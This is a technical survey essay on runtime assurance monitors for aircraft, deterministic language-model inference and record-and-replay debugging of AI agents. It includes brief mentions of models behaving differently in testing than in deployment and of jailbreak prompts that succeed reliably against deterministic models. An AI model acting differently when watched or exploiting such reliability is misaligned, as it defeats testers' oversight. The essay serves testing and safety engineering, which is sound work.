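The backup does not always need its own proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The backup controller, which may be a neural network, keeps proposing escape plans. If a new plan fails the check, the system can still follow the last one that passed, as Hobbs and colleagues explain. Mehmood and colleagues prove that this design prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks occasionally give unsafe commands. Their proof still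 requires a reliable checker and a safe initial plan.

### Monitors in flight

In the best-documented example in service, a human pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The US Air Force began equipping F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. The system continually predicts the path that a recovery manoeuvre would follow and compares it with the terrain. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls it up.

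Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 rescue. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor was still shouting at him over the radio when Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a newer system, Guardrails, on a modified F-16 called the X-62 VISTA. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration, and Guardrails prevented this every time.

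Evidence from learned controllers is thinner:

- *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) combined run time assurance with reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. The demonstration used drones to represent spacecraft.
- Collins Aerospace added run time assurance to a Boeing system that uses a learned component to taxi an aircraft. When the team simulated a defect in the component, the monitor intervened and kept the system safe.
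- *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a neural network in control of a simulated VISTA, with a monitor to steer it away from another aircraft.
- *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) reports a live demonstration in 2021 of a learned system for avoiding other aircraft. The learned system failed relatively often, and the paper concludes that it needs a monitor.

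The tests with human pilots are relevant to learned controllers because the safety proof is the same for both, but they provide less evidence about performance. A network may approach the limits more often than a pilot does, and after an override it may encounter situations that were rare in its training. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, address this by retraining the network during operation. Their system also returns control to the network after an override, whereas in the traditional design the simple controller keeps control permanently.

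### What early switching costs

The car in the example stops exactly at the wall, which leaves no room for error. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car will hit the wall at 8.9 metres per second (32 km/h). A careful designer would assume the weaker braking and a delay of, say, half a second before the brakes take effect. At 20 metres per second, the monitor must then switch 60 metres from the wall instead of 40, so on a dry road with no delay the car would stop 20 metres short. The highest speed the monitor can allow at 40 metres falls from 20 metres per second to 16, a loss of 20%.

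The performance lost by switching early therefore depends on how far the designer's assumptions are from real conditions and how often the controller needs to operate near the limit, so there is no general figure for it. Hobbs and colleagues suggest several measures, including how long the backup is in control and the size of the range of states in which the main controller is free to act.

The designers of Auto GCAS studied pilots to decide how early the system could take over. In 1995, test pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In a dive that loses 900 feet per second, that allows the recovery to start up to 1,350 feet early. They ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot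 above preventing collisions, because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary recovery would probably be enough to make pilots turn it off.

Smoother intervention can reduce the loss. A monitor that returns control as soon as the danger passes may switch back and forth rapidly, which wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. Singletary and colleagues developed Guardrails because full switches to a backup often prevent an aircraft from completing its task. Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup's, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. Far from any limit, it doesn't affect how the aircraft flies.

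### When a proof can replace regular use

Amazon's fallback in 2001 was simple in one sense. In the version that AWS gives, it is a single line of code. But it would have failed the three tests that Sha sets for a backup:

- **Protection:** faults in the complex part must not damage the simple one. Amazon's failed caches sent all their work to the database and overloaded it.
- **Timeliness:** the backup must act within its time limits. The team had added the caches because the database was too slow.
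- **Fault tolerance:** the backup must work despite every fault that the designers have said it should survive. Amazon's fallback could not survive the failure of all the caches at once.

Simplicity in Sha's sense depends on how many states engineers have to consider, including the states of everything the backup relies on. For the F-16's recovery manoeuvre, these are mainly the aircraft's motion, the terrain and the condition of a few onboard systems. Software updates do not change the laws of motion, and one aircraft's recovery does not make another's harder. A cloud service's backup depends on thousands of other machines, their load and their latest software, so a proof about the backup's code would leave out most of what can go wrong.

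The two approaches are also closer in practice than they appear. An Auto GCAS computer predicts its recovery manoeuvre throughout the flight, which means much of the emergency code runs every day, as Gabrielson would want. The Boeing 777's secondary controller had long been in regular use on another aircraft.

Even a proven backup needs some regular use, because the proof depends on assumptions about the physical world. A driver can find out that the brakes have become weak only by using them. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) includes such use of the backup in a proposed flight test of a neural network that flies in formation. Some of the flights would replace the network with a scripted controller so that engineers could specifically test the collision avoidance and position limits.

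Engineers can therefore reasonably rely on proof instead of daily use when the backup depends on a few measurable quantities, has its own resources and works in conditions they can model. Otherwise, regular use under realistic load is the better test. The same concern applies to a language model that may behave differently in testing and in deployment. Some backups are hard to test either way. A driverless car may need to pull over in heavy traffic, and to do so safely it must recognise what is around it. Waymo's AI-based validation layer must do the same. No one can list every state such a backup must handle, and real emergencies are too rare to exercise it often, so its developers have to rely largely on simulation.

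A monitor and a backup also add parts that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run time assurance when a simple controller is good enough or when engineers can test the main controller exhaustively.

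## Language models that give the same output every time

When a program makes a mistake, engineers usually start by running it again on the same input. This often fails to reproduce a language model's mistake, because the model may answer the same question differently the second time, even with all deliberate randomness switched off. The differences come from rounding errors, which vary with the number of requests a server is handling at once. Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order of the calculations, so that the model gives exactly the same output each time, but this makes it slower. Early systems took roughly a third to two thirds longer, and newer ones have reduced the slowdown for some kinds of work.

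### How other people's requests change an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Chatbots usually pick the next token at random, with better odds for higher scores. With greedy decoding, the system always picks the token with the highest score. In exact arithmetic, greedy decoding would produce the same text every time for the same prompt.

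Computers round their results, however, and many language models use a 16-bit number format, BF16, that keeps only two or three significant digits. Just above 1, the next number BF16 can represent is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 changes the answer. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078125. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives a sum that also rounds down to 1.

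A model adds up thousands of numbers to compute each score. Graphics processors (GPUs) save time by dividing these sums among many small processors. The best way to divide them depends on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *CORUN* with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, and two processors. If the batch contains only this row, each processor adds half of it, and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four rows, each processor can take whole rows, and the result for this row is ((a + b) + c) + d.

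The other requests in the batch are therefore a hidden input, like the stored variable in Freedman's example. A tester who repeats a request cannot control which other requests arrive at the same time.

Most rounding differences are too small to change which token has the highest score, but near ties are common enough to matter. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under a different configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) found that processing a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the chosen token on 1.0% of prompts.

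One changed token can alter the rest of an answer, because the model generates each token from the text before it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches, with 512 tokens per answer. The two versions of an answer often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually had almost nothing in common. Even if each token had only a 0.1% chance of changing, 40% of 512-token answers would change somewhere.

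For an agent, a different token can mean a different action. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) tested 188 requests that required a model to call a function in another program. Changing the shape of the batch altered the call for two of the requests.

### Kernels that always add in the same order

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published a remedy in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) They sent a model the same request 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different completions. After they replaced the model's kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 completions were identical.

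A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of the batch. This means that it can't choose the fastest order for each batch size. In the example with four numbers, a kernel that always splits the row does unnecessary work when there are four rows, and one that never splits it leaves a processor idle when there is only one. Three operations need new kernels:

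- **Normalization** rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, which requires a sum over the whole list. Gond and colleagues found that Thinking Machines' kernel took up to 50% longer than a standard one.
- **Matrix multiplication** takes up most of the computing time. Standard kernels often divide each long sum among several processors when the batch is small, and the batch-invariant kernels give this up. In Gond and colleagues' test, the standard kernel reached 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant one 194 trillion. Part of the gap arose because the new kernel did not use some features of recent GPUs.
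- **Attention** combines information from all the earlier tokens in a text. The kernel has to divide these tokens into blocks at the same places every time.

Attention also restricts the scheduler, the program that decides what the GPU processes next. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a post by LMSYS, describes the problem in SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. In its example, two prompts of 6,000 tokens each are waiting, the GPU can take 8,192 tokens at a time, and attention uses blocks of 2,048. An ordinary scheduler would send the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, which cuts off the second prompt's second block after 144 tokens. If the first prompt were shorter, the cut would fall somewhere else. The deterministic scheduler sends the first prompt and only the first block of the second, leaving 144 places empty.

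### The cost in speed

In a speed test by Thinking Machines, a run took 26 seconds with standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The final version therefore took 61.5% longer than the standard one. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes this as a 61.5% loss in throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, but a run that takes 61.5% longer loses only 38% of its throughput.

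LMSYS built the Thinking Machines kernels into SGLang and reported slowdowns of 24% to 46% with two attention kernels, averaging 34.35%. With a third, the slowdown was 45% to 55%. In 50 trials of each test, ordinary SGLang gave up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode gave only one.

The two teams used different workloads, so the drop from 61.5% to 34.35% is not a reliable measure of progress. LMSYS also switched off SGLang's cache, which saves time by reusing earlier work on prompts that begin with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) points out that the published slowdown leaves out any effect of determinism on the cache.

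A single request that requires deterministic output can slow down every other request in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran ten ordinary requests together on SGLang and got 845 tokens per second in total. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised this to 931. When the eleventh request required deterministic output instead, the whole batch had to use the batch-invariant kernels, and throughput fell by 56%, to about 415. The loss was probably so large because the batch was small, and dividing the sums helps small batches most. On larger workloads, they measured losses of 24% to 36%.

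### Checking tokens and fixing the batch size

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, lets ordinary requests keep the fast kernels. For a request that needs an exact answer, it works as follows:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens with the fast kernels, in whatever batch is running.
2. It runs the model over these tokens again in a block of fixed size. Because the size never changes, neither does the order of addition.
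3. If the two versions agree, the server releases the tokens to the user. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first difference, takes the next one from the second version, and generates the rest again.

The second run takes little time because a GPU can process tokens in parallel once they have been written. The server replaces its stored intermediate results for these tokens with those from the second run, so that small rounding differences cannot affect later tokens. When one request in eleven was deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% fewer than with no deterministic requests.

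With blocks of 32 tokens, LLM-42 had to generate 6.8% more tokens than it delivered, and with blocks of 256 it had to generate 46.4% more. But small blocks make poor use of the GPU, so LLM-42 checks short blocks from several requests together.

CoRun, a system that Zhao and colleagues published in August 2026, instead keeps the batch size constant. With most standard kernels, a request gets the same result at any position in a batch as long as the batch size doesn't change. CoRun processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in a batch of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy entries. AWS uses the same constant-work approach in Route 53.

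On three large models, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of the batch-invariant mode in vLLM, another widely used serving program. In one test with 32 requests, generating the next token for all of them took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun loses its advantage when most of the places in the batch are empty, and with a single active request it was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 places.

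Which method is faster therefore depends on how many requests must be deterministic. LLM-42 suits a public service where few must be, and CoRun suits a large evaluation where all must be. Zhao and colleagues found LLM-42 slower than both CoRun and batch-invariant vLLM when every request had to be deterministic. Gond and colleagues, who used a smaller model and compared LLM-42 with SGLang's deterministic mode instead, had found LLM-42 faster in all but one such test. LLM-42 may also be less suitable for models that send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. In Zhao and colleagues' test, it discarded 45% of the tokens it generated for one such model, compared with 24% for an ordinary model of similar size. They suggest that a small rounding difference can send a token to a different subnetwork.

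BlockLock, which Qi and colleagues published in November 2026, fixes the number of requests in a batch and the space each one takes up. With four requests at a time, it took 5% to 7% longer than standard vLLM, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode took more than twice as long. The slowdown grows when prompts differ greatly in length, because the system has to pad the short ones. In one group of code-editing requests, a version of BlockLock took 43.5% longer than ordinary processing. BlockLock guarantees identical output only across runs with the same batch size.

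Developers can also write better batch-invariant kernels for a particular model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes two attention kernels that handle different workloads but add numbers in the same order. The report calls the remaining overhead negligible.

### When deterministic modes fail

Identical answers in a few tests don't prove that a system is deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) had a model process a prompt alone and in various batches, then checked whether all its scores for the next token were the same down to the last bit. The table shows how many of 296 comparisons matched.

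| System | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 177 | 70 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 | 193 |
| SGLang, standard | 156 | 81 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 | 206 |
| Vosti | 296 | 296 |

Both deterministic modes worked perfectly on one model and failed on the other. Qin and colleagues traced some of the failures to an attention kernel that ran or skipped a certain step depending on the length of the longest text in the batch, which changed how it divided the sums. They caution that a mismatch in the last bits is not necessarily a bug, because it may not change any token.

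*Same Request, Different Answer* found that outputs could vary even when requests were sent one at a time. Reusing cached text could change the output because it left the GPU fewer of the prompt's tokens to process at once. With the cache off, every output repeated exactly. Qi and colleagues found that a standard attention library gave varying results on one type of GPU even for a single request. In one case, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest possible step in BF16 at that size, which reversed the ranking of two tokens.

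To rule out such surprises, Qin and colleagues built a serving program called Vosti and formally verified that it is deterministic. They proved that scheduling and caching never change the inputs to a request's calculations, and that the kernels always perform these calculations in the same order. The proof for the main program took about 65,000 lines, compared with 14,000 for the program itself. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, and Vosti runs on only one GPU at a time. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes in a test that imitated long agent sessions.

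All of these guarantees depend on keeping the hardware and software the same. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) got identical results whenever it fixed the GPU model, the software versions, the number format and the way the work was divided among GPUs. Major updates to the kernel libraries changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. An engineer who wants to repeat an answer next year therefore needs to keep the old software as well as the prompt.

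### How far benchmark scores move

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four small models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 competition mathematics problems and MATH500 has 500 problems. FP32 is a 32-bit number format with much smaller rounding errors than BF16.

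| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, so their outputs have more chances to diverge. The first model's AIME score varied about as much as the share of heads in 30 coin tosses, which has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Its answers to the same problem varied in length by about 9,000 tokens. A five-point gap on AIME between single runs of two such models would be weak evidence about which was better.

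Scores vary less on MATH500 because changes in individual answers partly cancel out over 500 problems. The first model still produced different texts under different configurations for more than 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

A model often reaches the same final answer even when its text differs between runs. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, a 2026 study of how models reason, regenerated 50 long outputs from a model with standard kernels. Only one repeated word for word, but 41 led to the same verdict. With batch-invariant kernels, all 50 outputs of another model repeated exactly.

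FP32 greatly reduces the variation, but Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative stores the model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Neither guarantees identical output, because the result of 32-bit addition also depends on the order in which numbers are added. For example, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 differ in the last bits.

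Researchers who only want a reliable score can instead sample the model's tokens at random, run the test many times and report the average. Yuan and colleagues recommend this to anyone with enough computing power. For the first model in the table, averaging 16 runs of AIME in BF16 reduced the standard deviation across configurations to 1.7 points, and averaging 64 reduced it to 0.4.

### Reinforcement learning

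Exact repetition is also useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. To do this, the training program recalculates how likely the model was to write each token. But it usually runs different kernels than the server that produced the answers, so it calculates slightly different probabilities and in effect trains the model on answers from a slightly different model.

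Small disagreements can build up over a long answer. If the training program overestimated the probability of every token by 0.1%, it would overestimate the probability of a 1,000-token answer by a factor of 2.7. In practice, errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

*Detent* (2026) describes a serving system that removes the disagreement by fixing every choice of kernel before the server starts. If the training program uses the same kernels and settings, only the batch differs, and batch-invariant kernels keep that difference from affecting the output. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 likewise made their kernels give identical results in training and in use, partly to make faulty hardware and software easier to find.

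LMSYS and the developers of slime, a training program, made the whole training process repeatable, and two separate runs of the same model then produced identical training curves. Engineers can use this repeatability to find bugs, because they can return to the exact step where a run went wrong. It is less useful for choosing between training methods. If an engineer changes one setting and the result improves, the change must have caused the improvement, but the same change might have made the result worse with a different random seed (the number that determines all the random choices).

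### What a repeatable answer can hide

A model can repeat a wrong answer exactly. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a serving program that returns zero for every score, which is deterministic but useless. Exact repetition makes a known fault easier to study, but testers still need a test oracle to detect the fault.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to deterministic inference altogether. They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and that showing only one hides how the model behaves. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 1% of randomly sampled answers to a certain prompt. With greedy decoding, it might give the same safe answer every time, so a tester would learn no more from 1,000 attempts than from one. With random sampling, 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one dangerous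 answer. Joshi and colleagues report that tests with a single fixed answer systematically underestimate such risks. They also argue that determinism helps attackers, because a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards once will do so every time.

These are good reasons not to test a model with greedy decoding alone, but they don't count against batch invariance. SGLang's deterministic mode also supports random choices, which it derives from a user-supplied seed. A tester can run the same prompt with seeds 1 to 300 to see the range of answers, then reproduce a dangerous one exactly by reusing its seed. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate randomness from rounding effects, and call exact repetition "extremely valuable" for debugging and some audits. Testers also need to vary the prompt, because Joshi and colleagues found that models often failed on reworded prompts even when they seemed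 perfectly reliable on the standard ones.

A harder problem is that users may not get the version that engineers test. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, so a service may well use the faster kernels for its customers. Freedman saw the same drawback in opening up a program for testing. A failure that depended on a near tie between two tokens may not recur when an engineer repeats the request in deterministic mode. If the failure happened to an agent, the engineer must also reproduce everything the agent's tools returned.

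## Replaying an AI agent's run

To repeat an agent's failure, an engineer needs the same inputs as well as a model that gives the same output for them every time, and the web pages, databases and files the agent used may have changed since. Record and replay saves what the agent received from outside during a run and supplies it again later. Recording adds little overhead, and engineers can use the recording to test a fix against a real incident or to find the step that caused a failure. But a recording covers only one run, so it has no responses to requests the agent didn't make the first time.

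*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that current testing tools offer limited support for replaying agents. It calls for a theory of agent testability that builds on controllability and observability.

### What a recording must contain

Programmers already use record and replay to debug ordinary software. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugger that began at Mozilla. A processor is mostly deterministic, so rr saves only what could vary, mainly the data the operating system returns to the program and the exact moments at which it interrupts the program. During a replay, rr runs the program again and supplies the saved data at the same points, so the program passes through the same states as before.

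To avoid unpredictable interactions between parallel threads, rr runs only one thread at a time. Programs that do little in parallel take less than twice as long as usual under rr, but highly parallel ones slow down much more.

For an agent, the recording must include:

- every model output, with the full request that produced it
- every tool result, including errors
- the time, whenever the agent's code reads the clock
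- random seeds, and how far the program has got through each random sequence
- the starting state of any files or databases that the agent uses.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a framework that restricts how programmers write agents so that runs can be replayed. Their code must get the time and any random numbers from the framework instead of reading the clock or generating the numbers itself. The framework does not check this in advance, but in a strict replay it compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference.

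A replay can diverge from the original run if the saved state omits a single item. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. The restored copies of each state all behaved alike, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed a problem. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the random sequence, and once Pakhomov and Nijkamp added it, all 24 matched the original run.

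### A run that fails at step seven

Suppose an agent handles a complaint about a late parcel in ten steps. In the first five, it reads the complaint and looks up the customer, the order, the delivery date and any earlier refunds. It opens the compensation policy in step six and refunds $50 in step seven, although the policy limits refunds to $20. It then emails the customer, updates the order and closes the case.

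An engineer suspects that the agent overlooked the limit because it comes at the end of a long document. To find out, the engineer does the following:

1. Restart the agent in a test copy of the shop's systems, so that no real money moves.
2. Replay steps one to six, giving the agent the recorded answer to every model call and tool call.
3. Change one thing, by moving the limit to the top of the policy text that the agent receives in step six.
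4. Let the model and the tools run live from step seven.

If the agent now refunds $20, the new layout may have helped, or the model may have produced a different output by chance. If the model outputs the right amount in 20% of attempts with the original layout, three attempts with no change have a 49% chance of producing at least one success. The engineer therefore has to run both versions many times and compare their success rates.

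*AgentAssay* (2026) gives a formula for the number of runs that each version needs. If the success rates are p and q, and the engineer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it comes to

n ≈ 6.2 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

If the new layout raises the success rate from 20% to 60%, the engineer needs 16 runs of each version to detect the improvement, but 229 if the rate rises only to 30%. With replay, each run has only four live steps, so the 32 runs in the first case take 128 live steps instead of 320.

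### Repairs and lucky reruns

Some methods for repairing a failed agent run repeat the whole task, perhaps with feedback, and count any success as a repair. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of this success is luck. They gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems and collected 536 failed runs. Retrying each task from scratch up to three times succeeded in 6.9% of cases. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer, or adding a second agent to criticise it, did no better.

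Some successful runs also depended on luck. When Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 39 of the 54 failed at least once. Some apparent repairs were not real. In one task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. In a rerun, it failed to find the data and guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the benchmark accepted this answer as correct.

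Luan and colleagues' system, SymTrace, replays a run up to a suspicious step, adds an instruction about the suspected problem, and then continues the run live. A single attempt repaired 20% of the failures. Intervening at a random step without an instruction repaired only 3.7%, so replay alone does not explain the improvement. The experiment does not separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of the instruction.

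SymTrace also reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for full reruns. Its advantage was about 10 percentage points when it could reuse only two or three recorded events, as in most cases, and 26 points when it could reuse nine or more. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and it sometimes made mistakes.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows a model a failed run from a simulated online shop and asks it to replace one action. The original agent then continues five times from the new action and five times from its own old one. The old action's success rate measures how often the agent succeeds by luck, and the score is the new action's success rate minus that rate. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models scored 51 percentage points, but the gaps between models were too small to establish a ranking.

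### Finding the step that caused a failure

An engineer who doesn't suspect a particular step can use replay to search for the cause of a failure. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) tests a step by keeping everything before it as recorded, then repeatedly letting the model choose again at that step and continue to the end of the run. If failures become less common, the original choice at that step may have contributed to the failure.

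A new choice at step three also leads to new choices at steps four to ten, so step three can seem important just because the agent gets another chance at step seven. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. If a new choice at step seven often prevents the wrong refund and one at step eight never does, step seven gets the blame.

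This rule is not enough when two mistakes cause a failure together. In one of Shah's tests, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the model chooses again. A new choice at the first step means the second is chosen again too, so the failure rate drops from 100% to 9%. A new choice at the second step alone reduces it to 30%. The two drops add up to 161 percentage points, more than the 91 there were to explain.

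Shah divides the blame between the two steps with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The calculation starts with new choices at both steps, where the failure rate is 9%, and puts the recorded mistakes back one at a time. Whichever mistake is put back first raises the rate by 21 points, to 30%, and the other raises it by 70 points, to 100%. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each step 45.5 points. Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points.

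Shah validated the method only on small artificial examples with known causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that he gives no figure for how closely his replays match the original runs.

The search can also require many live steps. Trying every step of a ten-step run with 20 continuations each would take 1,100. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) trained a small program to predict which events are worth replaying. On unfamiliar kinds of runs, it found 93% of the events that a full set of replays would have ranked in the top five.

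### Turning an incident into a test

After fixing a fault, engineers want a test that will fail if the fault returns. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a system that makes such tests from recorded incidents. The system records the agent's model calls, tool calls and decisions about what to do next. In cut-point replay, the engineer chooses which of these run live with new code, and the system supplies recorded answers for the rest.

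In one of the six incidents, an agent was supposed to sell about $1,000 of stock but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The fix is a limit in the trading tool. A test that replayed everything, including the tool's recorded response, would show the bad trade even with the limit in place. The cut-point test sends the recorded request to the tool's current code, so it fails without the limit and passes with it. The tests gave the correct result for all six incidents.

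Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing ">" with "≥". The cut-point tests detected 51 of them, and tests that replayed everything detected none. Of the 141 changes that the cut-point tests missed, 110 had no effect on the recorded input, and 31 changed only details that the tests ignore. None of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through, but some could let through a slightly different unsafe action, because each recording tests only one input.

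Recording added 23 microseconds per call, which is negligible next to a model call of a few hundred milliseconds. These results show the mechanism works, but not how many real faults it would catch, because Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together and used simulated model calls. Their system does not record parallel tool calls, and it can miss a change in the order of calls.

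### Replacing the model with a recording

For a routine task, a recording can replace the model entirely. The LOOP Skill Engine, which Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Good to Go*, lets a model carry out a repeated task once and records its tool calls. It then turns details such as the date into blanks and repeats the calls on schedule, filling in the blanks each time. In one example, the model checks the time, runs a weather program for Beijing and writes the result to a log.

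A task that runs every half hour would use 720,000 tokens a month with a model and 1,050 with the engine, all 1,050 in the first run. The average time for the weather task fell from 7.8 seconds to 0.9, and 100 repeats used the same tools in the same order. The title also claims 99% success, but the experiments measured token use, speed and repeatability, not how often the results were right.

The fixed procedure is much easier to test than the agent, because an engineer can read a short list of steps once. If the model did the task correctly 95% of the time, it would make about 72 scattered mistakes over 1,440 runs a month. A recording would instead have a 95% chance of being right every time and a 5% chance of repeating the same mistake until someone notices. The engine's automatic checks reject recordings that contain error messages, but they don't detect whether the model chose the wrong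 city.

However, the procedure cannot adapt as a model can. It has no branches, so it cannot send a warning only when a storm is coming. It also does not check what its tools return. If the weather program returned an apology instead of a forecast, the procedure would log the apology, whereas a model might try another source.

### When a recording no longer fits

A recording becomes outdated when engineers change the agent. ActiveGraph looks up each recorded model output by a fingerprint of the whole request, so even a small edit to the prompt prevents a match. The framework then calls the model again, or stops if the replay is strict.

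Recorded tool results can remain useful after the model changes. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes testing a new model on past investigations by giving it the old tool results and comparing its conclusions with the old ones. This works only as long as the new model asks for the same information. Testing driverless cars on recorded drives has a similar weakness, because the recorded traffic cannot react when the car makes a different decision.

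Even an unchanged agent may make different tool calls when it is rerun. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 invented data problems. The agent reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the problems, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%.

Designers have to decide what happens when the agent makes a call that is not in the recording. The test system in *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports a miss. *Firefly* (2026) has a language model generate a response from similar recorded calls if the new call differs only slightly from them, and otherwise returns an error. This lets the agent continue more often, but the test then depends partly on generated responses that may be wrong.

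The choice of what to replay also affects whether a run can finish. In September 2026, *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reported that its recorder replayed ten test scenarios without any live model calls. Only two ran to completion, because the recorder did not replay tool results. An October version replays them for some tools.

Replaying a tool's recorded answer also does not repeat the tool's effects. Suppose the refund agent had opened a case file in step three. The replay would return the old confirmation, but the test database would not contain the file, and a live step that looked for it would fail. Luan and colleagues therefore require engineers to reset or restore any outside state that the live steps depend on.

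Recordings contain whatever the agent saw, which may include passwords and customers' personal details. Chawla and Koul's system removes sensitive values before it saves anything. Removing all of them is hard. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder removed all 14 types of login credential that he had planted in a test, but he notes in his October technical report that the recorder's standard scanner can miss passwords, some access tokens and personal data in general. Removing too much can also break the replay, because a later step may need the missing value.

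## Agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted data

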